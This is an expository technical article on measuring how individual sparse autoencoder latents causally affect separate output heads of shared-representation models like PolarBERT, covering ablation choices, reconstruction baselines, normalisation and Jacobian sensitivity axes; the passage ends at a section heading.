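# Testing whether sparse autoencoder latents affect different output heads of a model

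## What does it mean for a latent to matter to an output head?

A neural network often has to make several kinds of prediction about the same input. In one common design, a large *trunk*, or backbone, turns the input into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a few small *output heads* each turn that vector into one kind of prediction. The vector is called the *shared representation* because all the heads take it as input.

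PolarBERT, a model of light pulses in the IceCube neutrino telescope, condenses each event into 256 numbers. In the version that Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, one head uses those numbers to predict the neutrino's direction and another uses them to predict how wrong that direction will be. DINOv2, the image model that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, serves heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Poupart (2024) describes the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. It has one trunk shared by three heads, which output a policy over next moves, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and the number of moves left. A head can also be trained after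 its trunk. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the uncertainty head on a frozen PolarBERT trunk that had already been trained together with the direction head.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits the shared representation into *latents*, which people then try to name, such as "bright event", "object boundary" or "threatened rook". In a model with several heads, changing a latent may alter one head's prediction but not another's. Saying that the model uses the named concept is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which heads the latent affects.

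### From neurons to latents

Fel and colleagues give three reasons against using single neurons, the individual entries of the vector, as the unit to inspect. One neuron responds to several unrelated things. The choice of axes is arbitrary, since a head that begins with a linear map could work equally well from a rotated copy of the vector. A catalogue with one concept per neuron could also never hold more concepts than there are neurons. That limit is severe, because a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If only a few of these are active on any one input, they interfere little, and a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The working assumption behind SAEs is that networks represent concepts this way. Fel and colleagues adopted it for DINOv2 but then found the representations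 partly dense.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the representation $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, into a longer code $z$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions many small positive ones too. The decoder rebuilds the representation as a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

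$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j f_j$$

Each $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$ on this input, and $f_j$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping the code sparse, and the standard loss, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) states in this form, has one term for each aim:

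$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Their SAE represents PolarBERT's 256 numbers with 1,024 latents, and in each batch of events it keeps only the largest positive latent values, enough to average 16 active latents per event. It recovers about 99.4% of the variance in the representation, while Fel and colleagues' dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2 recovers a little over 88%. This difference matters because experiments on latents cannot test the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

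This training uses no labels, so the latents have no names. People usually name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is largest. To score such names at scale, researchers have a language model draft a description from examples and then predict which held-out texts will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the share of correct predictions as the score. PolarBERT allows a harder test, because physicists can measure properties of each event. One of its latents is high on events with a lot of light and few "auxiliary" pulses (pulses that the detector did not fully digitise and that are more prone to noise), so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call it "bright-clean". When one bright, clean event and one dim, auxiliary-dominated event are picked at random, the latent is higher on the bright one about 91% of the time.

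All of this evidence concerns the inputs that make a latent fire. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good description predicts when a latent fires but doesn't establish its causal role. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores latents of Google's Gemma 2 language models separately on how well they match a concept in the text and how well they push the output towards it. Latents with a high input score were relatively poor at steering the model.

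### Decodable, selective, causal

People run three different claims together when they say that a model "uses" brightness.

The weakest claim is that brightness is *decodable*, meaning that some simple model can recover it from the representation. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear model trained on labelled examples to predict brightness from $h$, using any or all of its entries. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but it may not show that the model uses it, because a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation touches (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

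A latent is *selective* for brightness when it individually tracks brightness, even after controlling for the obvious confounders. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched their positive and negative events on pulse count, total charge, non-auxiliary pulse count and the two angles of the true direction, then rescored each latent. The bright-clean latent's score fell from 0.91 to 0.79, which still passed. A property can be decodable even if no single latent is selective for it. Linear probes recovered measures of how elongated or compact an event is, with $R^2$ between 0.46 and 0.65, but no single latent passed the tests for event shape.

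A latent is *causal* for a head when changing the latent changes what the head outputs. A latent can fire selectively without being causal, and the clearest examples come from small models. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained two-block transformers on artificial languages, including one made of arithmetic expressions in prefix notation. They found a latent that fires exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence, so it looks like the model's counter. But when they fixed the latent at zero, at its largest magnitude and at the negative of that, the model still generated the number of expressions each prompt needed (four, one, two and eight). Changing a latent that fired only on adjectives also hardly changed the share of adjectives in the output.

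A component can also affect a model's output when probes decode little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects and copied internal activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the activation of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the last layers, probes at the same positions were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect.

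The distinction is older than the use of SAEs to interpret language models, which became common around 2023. By 2019 researchers knew that a probe can beat chance at predicting labels that are linguistically meaningless noise. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that probes can decode. They trained probes for a grammatical property, deleted every direction those probes relied on, and passed the rest of the representation to BERT's word-prediction layer, which is an output head in the sense used here. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. Probes could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting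 that information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged at 94.2%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

The method is imprecise. To remove syntactic dependency labels, it had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%. Deleting as many random dimensions reduced it to 12.3%, so the drop is weak evidence about syntax in particular. Removing one latent is a much smaller change.

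### The effect of one latent on one head

Write $D$ for the decoder, $g$ for a head, $z_i$ for the code of input $i$, and $z_i^{(j)}$ for the same code with only latent $j$ changed. The effect of latent $j$ on head $g$ is the expected change in the head's output:

$$\Delta_j(g) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\,g\big(D(z_i^{(j)})\big) - g\big(D(z_i)\big)\right]$$

Both terms use the rebuilt vector because using the original $h$ in the second term would mix the effect of removing a latent with the SAE's reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for the single-input version of the formula. The experimenter chooses both the new value of latent $j$ (zero, a value from another class of inputs, or a multiple of its original value) and the measure of change. Subtraction suits a single number, such as a predicted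 error, while the angle between the two outputs suits a predicted direction.

A linear head shows what the formula contains. If $g(h) = Wh + b$, the change on one input is

$$\left(z'_j - z_j\right) W f_j$$

where $z'_j$ is the new value. Take a representation of just two numbers and a latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$. Head A outputs the first number and head B the second. Raise the latent by 3, and A's output rises by 3 while B's does not change at all. The latent has the same value, name and decoder direction in both cases, and a probe on the representation would decode it perfectly. Only $W$ differs. With a nonlinear head the slope varies from input to input, so one has to run the head to find out, but the dependence on $g$ remains.

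A claim that a latent is causal is incomplete unless it names an output head. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues test causal relevance only relative to a specific head, and in their model the bright-clean latent was causal for uncertainty but inert for direction. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about a model's internals should specify the exact quantity it is about, the interventions it covers and the output it measures. Asking whether a latent is "the honesty feature" leaves all three unspecified.

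In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared two outputs in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with no second head of its own. They attached a truth probe, which is formally a small linear head, to layer 20 and compared its score with the model's own True/False answer. Among the latents most aligned with the probe, they separated those to which the model's answer was also sensitive (shared latents) from those that mattered to the probe alone (probe-only latents). Removing 16 shared latents flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 probe-only latents and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe's score showed the reverse pattern, with a relative shift of 0.24 for probe-only latents and 0.05 for shared ones. Part of this contrast comes from how they formed the groups, since they excluded latents with a strong gradient on the answer from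 the probe-only set. The experiment shows a difference of degree between the two outputs, because removing probe-only latents still flipped some answers, and it leaves open whether any of those latents has no effect at all on the answer.

A claim that a latent matters to a head should also specify the inputs, because $\Delta_j(g)$ is an average over them. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about where phrases end, BERT's word prediction improved by 0.3 points if the target word was visible in the input and fell by 1.5 points if it was masked. Effects can also cancel, leaving a signed mean near zero despite large changes on every input, so reports should also give the typical size of the change. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for the next word. Few latents pushed those scores in a consistent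 direction. The effects of latents involved in copying a word from the prompt were mostly scattered, as one would expect if the latent supports the copying and the prompt supplies the word.

### At the head's input, or earlier in the trunk

PolarBERT's heads receive only the final 256-number summary, so no information can reach them by another route. If a change to that vector does not alter the direction head's output, the head does not respond to that change. This is an unusually clean causal test for a neural network. It can still mislead because other latents in the vector may carry much the same information, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also removed whole families of related latents together.

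Components earlier in the trunk can affect the output through many paths. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes these paths with terms from causal inference. The *total effect* of a component is the change in the output when one replaces the component's value and lets the consequences spread through the rest of the network. The *direct effect* counts only the straight path from the component to the output, and the *indirect effect* covers all the other paths. On factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that deleting a layer usually had a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though deletion should also break whatever depends on that layer. When they deleted attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than before and partly compensated. Later work by Rushing and Nanda, reviewed in *Every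 Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), attributes such self-repair partly to LayerNorm, which rescales the activations, and partly to a sparse set of neurons. An early component can therefore contribute a good deal to the output in the intact network and still look unimportant when someone removes it.

Whether replacing a representation changes a head's output can depend on the layer alone, as Huang and Chang's counting model shows. Its head takes its input from a summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the token there with one from another image did not change the prediction. The same replacement in the final layers flipped it. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still writing information from the image patches into the summary token, so later layers can overwrite the replacement.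 A latent in PolarBERT raises the same doubt. After the second block, it tracks an event's depth in the detector almost perfectly (0.986 on the scale where bright-clean scores 0.91), but later blocks can still bring in geometry from the individual pulses, so the direction prediction need not depend on that latent.

When several heads take the same vector $h$ as input, recording $h$ makes an intervention earlier in the model easier to interpret, because the intervention can affect the heads only through $h$. If one head's output changes and another's does not, then $h$ has changed and the second head is insensitive to that particular change. If neither output changes, both heads may be insensitive to the change in $h$, or the rest of the trunk may have cancelled the intervention's effect, leaving $h$ unchanged. Comparing $h$ with and without the intervention distinguishes these two cases.

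## How is a latent removed or changed, and how is the effect on a head measured?

An intervention on a latent takes five steps, with the weights of the trunk, the SAE and the heads frozen throughout.

1. Encode. Run an input through the trunk to get $h$, then run $h$ through the SAE's encoder to get the code $z$.
2. Edit. Give latent $j$ a new value $z'_j$ and leave the rest of the code alone.
3. Decode. Turn the edited code, $z^{(j)}$, back into a vector of the size the heads expect.
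4. Run each head on that vector.
5. Compare each head's output with its output on a baseline vector.

Because the decoder only adds up directions, steps 2 and 3 amount to a single push:

$$D(z^{(j)}) = D(z) + (z'_j - z_j)\,f_j$$

The experimenter moves the vector along the latent's decoder direction by a chosen amount, and every head receives the same edited vector. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues held out 2% of their million simulated events for these interventions, so none of those events had been used to train the SAE or name its latents.

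### What to put in the latent's place

| Intervention | New value $z'_j$ | Change in the representation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-z_j f_j$ | Does the head need the latent's contribution? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar z_j$, the latent's average over a reference set | $(\bar z_j - z_j) f_j$ | Does the head need the latent to vary between inputs? |
| Resampling | $z_j(x')$, from a random other input $x'$ | $(z_j(x') - z_j) f_j$ | Does the head need this input's own value? |
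| Writing | $w_j$, from a chosen input or class | $(w_j - z_j) f_j$ | Can the latent move the head in a predicted direction? |
| Dose response | $s z_j$, for a range of $s$ | $(s-1) z_j f_j$ | How does the output vary with the latent's strength? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads, splits a component's value into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A latent that has nearly the same value on every input gives a head almost no information about the input, but zeroing it may still severely damage the prediction.

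Removal also has no effect on inputs where the latent is already off. PolarBERT's bright-clean latent fires on about 14% of events, so the average effect over all events is about a seventh of the average over events where it fires. Researchers should state which average they are reporting.

Writing a value into a latent can activate it where it was off. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues wrote latent values typical of clean events into auxiliary-dominated events, and vice versa. In a stricter version, they also zeroed the latents that marked the original class. Removing a latent may leave a head's output unchanged because other latents carry the same information, but writing a large value into that latent may still change the output.

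Dose response includes removal as the point $s = 0$, and $s = 1$ leaves the code unedited. The shape of the curve can show effects that a single removal doesn't. If the output rises steadily with $s$, the latent acts as a quantity for the head. If the head's error is lowest at $s = 1$ and grows on both sides, the head depends on the latent staying near its natural value, and a larger value doesn't simply mean a larger quantity.

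### Two latents and two heads

In a small example, the representation has two numbers, and there are two latents with decoder directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no decoder bias. On one input the code is $z = (2, 1)$, so $h = 2f_1 + f_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$. Head A multiplies the representation by the weights $(1, 0)$, and head B multiplies it by $(0.8, -0.6)$.

| | Representation | Head A | Head B |
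|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Latent 2 removed | (2.0, 0) | 2.0 (change −0.6) | 1.6 (no change) |
| Latent 1 removed | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 (change −2.0) | 0 (change −1.6) |

Latent 1 causally affects both heads. Latent 2 affects only A, because its decoder direction is perpendicular to B's weights: $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Raising latent 2 from 1 to 3 adds 1.2 to A's output and leaves B's unchanged. Latent 2 affects A even though A's weights match latent 1's direction exactly, because the two latents' decoder directions overlap.

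The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one latent raised this probability to 0.403, while zeroing another barely changed it, even though the second edit was four times as large. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

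### The right baseline

In the example the SAE rebuilt $h$ perfectly. Suppose instead that the true representation is $h = (2.7, 0.7)$ and the SAE still returns $\hat h = (2.6, 0.8)$. Head B outputs 1.74 on the true vector and 1.6 on the reconstruction with latent 2 removed. Subtracting one from the other gives an "effect" of −0.14, although B cannot respond to latent 2 at all. The comparison has mixed two things:

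$$g(D(z^{(j)})) - g(h) = \underbrace{g(D(z^{(j)})) - g(\hat h)}_{\text{effect of the latent}} + \underbrace{g(\hat h) - g(h)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

There are two ways to avoid this. One compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited reconstruction, as Hoang and colleagues do. The other starts from the original vector and subtracts only the latent's contribution:

$$g(h - z_j f_j) - g(h)$$

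Tiwari and colleagues use the second method. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) get the same vector by decoding the edited code and adding back the error term $h - \hat h$. The first and second methods both give −0.6 for A and 0 for B in the example, and they agree for any linear head. They can differ for a nonlinear head because they start from different points.

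The advantage of subtracting from the original activation is that the edit starts from a vector the trunk produced. This matters most when the SAE reconstructs poorly. The reconstructions of Tiwari and colleagues had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so a reconstruction baseline would have differed somewhat from the model's own activations. PolarBERT's SAE reconstructs much more accurately.

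The choice of baseline can matter for small effects. Replacing PolarBERT's representation with its unedited reconstruction rotates the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, while Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues count a latent as causal for direction if its effect is at least 0.05°. Their printed formula for the uncertainty head subtracts the output on the original representation instead of the output on the unedited reconstruction. If the experiments follow the formula, each reported shift includes the shift from reconstruction. Their matched controls, which remove other latents in the same way, would share that offset, so comparing against them largely cancels it. Comparing a shift with their fixed minimum effect of 0.02 does not cancel it, so the formula matters most for results close to that minimum.

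### Comparing degrees with log errors and logits

Effects on different heads can't be compared directly because they are measured on different scales. A change in the output of PolarBERT's direction head is measured in degrees. Its uncertainty head predicts $\log(1 + \text{error in degrees})$, so an increase of 0.1 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.1. Effects on a language model are usually measured in logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next words.

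One solution is to divide each effect by the effect of replacing the whole representation with its mean, $\bar h$:

$$R_j(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\; d\big(g(D(z_i^{(j)})),\; g(D(z_i))\big)}{\mathbb{E}_i\; d\big(g(\bar h),\; g(h_i)\big)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance suited to the head. The head gives the same output for every input when it receives $\bar h$, so the denominator measures how far its predictions move when it loses all information about the input. For PolarBERT, the denominator is 56.4° for direction and 0.85 for the predicted log error.

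Dividing each head's change by its average change under mean replacement can change the ranking of heads. In the worked example, removing latent 1 changed head A by 2.0 and head B by 1.6. If mean replacement changes A by 4 on average and B by 2, the normalised effects are 0.5 and 0.8, so latent 1 has the larger normalised effect on B.

Guo and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of the output within each task. For a linear head with a single output, the two scales are closely related, because the head's output on $\bar h$ is its average output, so mean replacement moves each prediction by its deviation from that average. With a nonlinear head, $g(\bar h)$ may be unlike any prediction the head makes for a real input, which would distort the first scale.

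### Outputs, errors and signs

Normalising only works if the numerator and denominator measure the same thing. PolarBERT's minimum effect for the direction head, 0.05°, is a change in the output's error (its angle from the true direction), but the 56.4° scale is a change in the output itself. The ratio of the two, 0.09%, therefore doesn't show that the direction head has a much lower threshold than the other head, whose minimum effect of 0.02 is 2.4% of its scale.

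The gap between these two measures can be large. Suppose that removing a latent rotates every prediction by a small angle $\delta$, in directions unrelated to the truth. About half the predictions get closer to the truth and half get further away. If the original error is $\psi$, the average error rises by only about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{4}\cot\psi$$

with angles in radians. The direction head's mean error is about 59°. At that error, a rotation of 4.4° would raise the average error by just 0.05°. At an error of 20°, the median for the brightest fifth of events, a rotation of about 2° would do it. A latent could therefore turn the predictions by several percent of the 56.4° scale and still pass as inert. The way to rule this out is to report the angle between the predictions before and after the edit. For the uncertainty head, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues do report the change in output.

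Error is the right measure for testing whether a latent helps prediction. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, removed sets of latents whose activity tracks how story-like a text is, and measured the rise in next-word prediction loss. In all three language models they tested, the loss rose more for more story-like texts (correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, against roughly zero for random sets of the same size). This is evidence that these latents help to predict stories, but it doesn't show how the predictions changed.

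Tiwari and colleagues' experiment shows why both measures are useful. On 800 statements, removing 16 latents shared by the probe and the model changed the answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. Accuracy, which had been 40% under an instruction to deceive, did not improve. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the answers had shifted towards "False".

Signs need similar care. A signed average shows whether a latent pushes the output in the expected direction, but with mean ablation and a linear head the changes always cancel completely:

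$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\bar z_j - z_{ij})\big]\, W f_j = 0$$

This holds however strongly the head depends on the latent, as long as the average is taken over the same inputs that defined $\bar z_j$. In that case a signed mean can't measure the effect, so it has to be measured as an absolute or squared change. Cancellation also happens between latents. When Tiwari and colleagues removed larger shared sets, the share of flipped answers rose until the set had about 96 latents and then fell, because the lower-ranked latents had the opposite effect.

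PolarBERT's uncertainty effects are signed means, in which increases and decreases can cancel, whereas the 0.85 is a mean absolute change. Dividing the effects by 0.85 can therefore understate how far a typical prediction moves.

### Inputs the head never met

The main objection to ablation is that the edited vector may be unlike anything the head saw in training. A large change in output could then be a malfunction that says little about how the head normally works. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) criticizes zero ablation because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's component.

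There is some reason to set a sparse latent to zero, since zero is its most common value. The bright-clean latent, for example, is zero on about 86% of events. The objection to zeroing is stronger for dense latents, which are active on a large share of inputs, and for removing many latents at once.

Editing sparse latents can still produce unnatural representations, though, because a natural value for one latent may not occur naturally with the values of the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural representations form a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates are natural. Resampling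 and writing can also produce such combinations. Grant and colleagues also found that an SAE's reconstructions differed measurably from a language model's natural activations even without edits.

They argue that such a departure is harmless to claims about a computation if the computation cannot respond to it, and dangerous if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. With several heads, the same edit can be harmless for one head and dangerous for another. In the worked example, removing latent 2 could create a vector that no input produces. Head B's output would still be exactly right, but the change in head A's output might be hard to interpret. The objection therefore casts more doubt on "causal" verdicts than on "inert" ones.

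Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a value can do damage. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination it cannot handle. To reduce spoofing they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage. For one latent and one head, that constant is

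$$a_j^*(g) = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_i\; d\big(g(D(z_i^{(j \leftarrow a)})),\; g(D(z_i))\big)$$

where $z_i^{(j \leftarrow a)}$ is the code with latent $j$ set to $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average of the damage done by the constants it draws, and that average cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their argument, most of the effect measured with zero ablation was spoofing. These figures probably overstate the problem for a latent that is usually off, because the components tested were whole attention heads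 and layers, whose usual value is not zero.

Optimal ablation can make heads harder to compare because the best constant depends on $g$. Two heads could get different edits, and a difference between their results would then come partly from the edits. This problem doesn't arise with linear heads and squared differences, because the best constant is the latent's mean for every head that responds to the latent. With nonlinear heads, it seems safer to give every head the same edit and to repeat the test with a second kind of replacement.

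The choice of replacement value matters more in some cases than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of individual units in seven language models. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, where average activations were close to zero, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the neurons most important to one domain lowered accuracy there by 8.5 points, while setting them to their means lowered it by 6.2. In another domain, the drops were 6.2 and 8.0 points. With either method, accuracy outside the domain fell by less than a point, so the effect remained selective. The ranking of components by importance may be less stable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports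 that gradient-based methods that identify important components well when replacements come from other inputs do much less well under zero ablation.

Checking that the edited model still works also helps. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an effect only if the model kept answering "True" or "False", and it always did. The same check wouldn't work for PolarBERT's direction head, because it returns a valid direction for any input vector.

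A deeper version of the objection applies to every replacement value. Suppose the two numbers in a representation are equal on every natural input. A head that reads the first and a head that reads the second then make identical predictions on all natural inputs, but changing only the first number affects only the first head. Guo and colleagues prove a general form of this: if an edit leaves the space spanned by differences between natural activations, natural data cannot determine its effect. In their language models, nearly all of the typical steering edit (adding a fixed multiple of a decoder direction) fell outside the span they observed. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activation differences can span at most ten dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about larger samples. PolarBERT's thousands of test events could easily span all 256 dimensions. That would answer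 the strict form of the objection, but an edit within the span can still land outside the disc.

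## What does a head's Jacobian show, and when does it disagree with ablation?

Removing a latent can give the head a representation outside the range it was trained on. A derivative largely avoids this problem because it measures the head's response to a very small change, which keeps the representation close to the original. But the derivative can still be taken in a direction along which real inputs never vary.

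The Jacobian of head $g$ on input $i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the head's outputs with respect to the entries of its input vector:

$$J_i = \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|_{h = h_i}$$

A head's Jacobian has one row per output and one column per entry of $h$. PolarBERT's direction head outputs a unit vector in three-dimensional space, so its Jacobian is 3 by 256. The uncertainty head outputs one number, so its Jacobian is one row of 256 slopes, usually called a gradient.

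### The first-order effect of removing a latent

A small step of length $\epsilon$ along a direction $v$ changes the output by about $\epsilon J_i v$. Removing latent $j$ moves the representation by $-z_{ij} f_j$, where $z_{ij}$ is the latent's value on input $i$. To first order, then,

$$g(h_i - z_{ij} f_j) - g(h_i) \approx -z_{ij}\, J_i f_j$$

The estimate depends on how active the latent is, which direction it moves the representation, and how steeply the head's output changes in that direction. Replacing $-z_{ij}$ with $z'_j - z_{ij}$ gives the estimated effect of setting the latent to a new value $z'_j$.

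For a linear head, $g(h) = Wh + b$, the Jacobian is $W$ everywhere, so the estimate is exact and reproduces the ablation results for both heads in the earlier two-latent example. If the two methods disagree on a linear head, the experiment contains a mistake, such as counting the SAE's reconstruction error as part of the latent's effect.

The formula also takes little compute. Multiplying $J_i$ by the matrix of all decoder directions gives an estimate for every latent at once, so one gradient calculation per event covers all 1,024 PolarBERT latents for the uncertainty head.

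Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a version for language models that needs even less computation. A language model ends with a normalisation and a linear map, the unembedding, which turns the representation into a score for every possible next word. Liu and Deng apply these last steps directly to a latent's decoder direction, even when the latent is many layers earlier. This assumes that the layers in between pass the direction on unchanged. To check the predictions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 100 latents per layer whose highest-scoring words formed a coherent group. They compared each one with a latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such group of words. Across 16 sets of removals, the chosen latent changed the score of its predicted word more than the matched latent did in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median changes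 were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. The weights therefore predict a real effect, though Liu and Deng tested each latent on the prompt where it was most active, which makes a large effect more likely.

### Sensitivity axes

We can learn little about a head in general from its Jacobian at a single input. On any one event, the uncertainty head's gradient points in one direction, and moving along any of the 255 directions perpendicular to it leaves the output unchanged to first order. The gradient's direction can also change from event to event.

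To summarise many inputs, take the head's average squared response to a unit step along $v$. Squaring stops positive and negative responses from cancelling:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|J_i v\|^2 = v^\top M v, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top J_i$$

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues computed $M$ from 8,000 events, after checking their Jacobians against the output changes from small finite steps. The unit vector that makes $v^\top M v$ largest is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, and it is the head's leading sensitivity axis. The next eigenvector is the most sensitive direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the mean squared response along its axis. Together they add up to the mean squared size of the whole Jacobian, so

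$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_l \lambda_l}$$

is the share of the head's total sensitivity that lies along axis $k$.

In a linear head with one output, the leading axis has a 100% share because the gradient is the same on every input. If the leading axis has a smaller share in a nonlinear head with one output, that head's gradient must point in different directions on different inputs.

Computing $M$ requires no SAE, which is its main advantage over ablating latents. $M$ can show that a head relies on a direction that the dictionary misses or spreads over many latents.

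Engineers use the same matrix to study simulations with many inputs and one output, in a method called active subspaces. They keep the few leading eigenvectors and approximate the output as a function of the input's coordinates along them. If the remaining eigenvalues are small, the mean squared error of this approximation is usually small too. The guarantee is weaker when the inputs form well-separated clusters, because a function can be flat within each cluster but differ greatly between clusters. Gradients measured at the inputs would not show that difference.

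**Stability.** An axis computed from one sample may be an accident of that sample, so researchers compute $M$ again on separate data and measure the angle between the two leading axes:

$$\theta = \arccos |v \cdot v'|$$

We take the absolute value because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. To compare the spaces spanned by several leading axes, we put the two sets of axes into the columns of matrices $V$ and $V'$. The singular values of $V^\top V'$ are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the two spaces, which are all zero if the spaces coincide.

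Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 256 dimensions this is about 0.06, or an angle of about 86°, so if the axes from two splits differ by only a few degrees, they are almost certainly estimates of the same axis. The same baseline applies when comparing an axis with a single decoder direction, but the best match in a whole dictionary will have a larger cosine by chance. Among 1,024 random directions, it would typically be about 0.2.

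A latent with a low cosine can still have a large effect on a head's output. If a linear head is sensitive to only one direction, a latent with value 10 and a cosine of 0.06 with that direction changes the output as much as a perfectly aligned latent with value 0.6.

**Standardisation.** Axes and cosines also depend on the units of the representation. Suppose we standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With the standard deviations on the diagonal of a matrix $S$,

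$$\tilde h = S^{-1}(h - \mu), \qquad \tilde J = JS, \qquad \tilde M = SMS$$

Standardising the entries of $h$ changes the latent's direction to $\tilde f_j = S^{-1} f_j$. Its predicted effect stays the same, because $\tilde J \tilde f_j = J f_j$, but the eigenvectors of $M$ generally change. For example, suppose a head outputs $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ has a standard deviation of 10 and $h_2$ has one of 0.1. In raw units, the head's axis is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which weights both entries equally. After standardising, the gradient is $(10, 0.1)$, so the axis points almost exactly along the first entry.

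The standardised axis better describes what moves this head on real inputs, where $h_2$ barely varies. But standardising each entry separately ignores correlations between entries, so $M$ can still have a large eigenvalue along a combination of entries that hardly varies in real data. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues express the Jacobians, the SAE, the probes and the principal components in one standardised frame, which at least makes their cosines comparable.

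### When the leading axis describes few inputs

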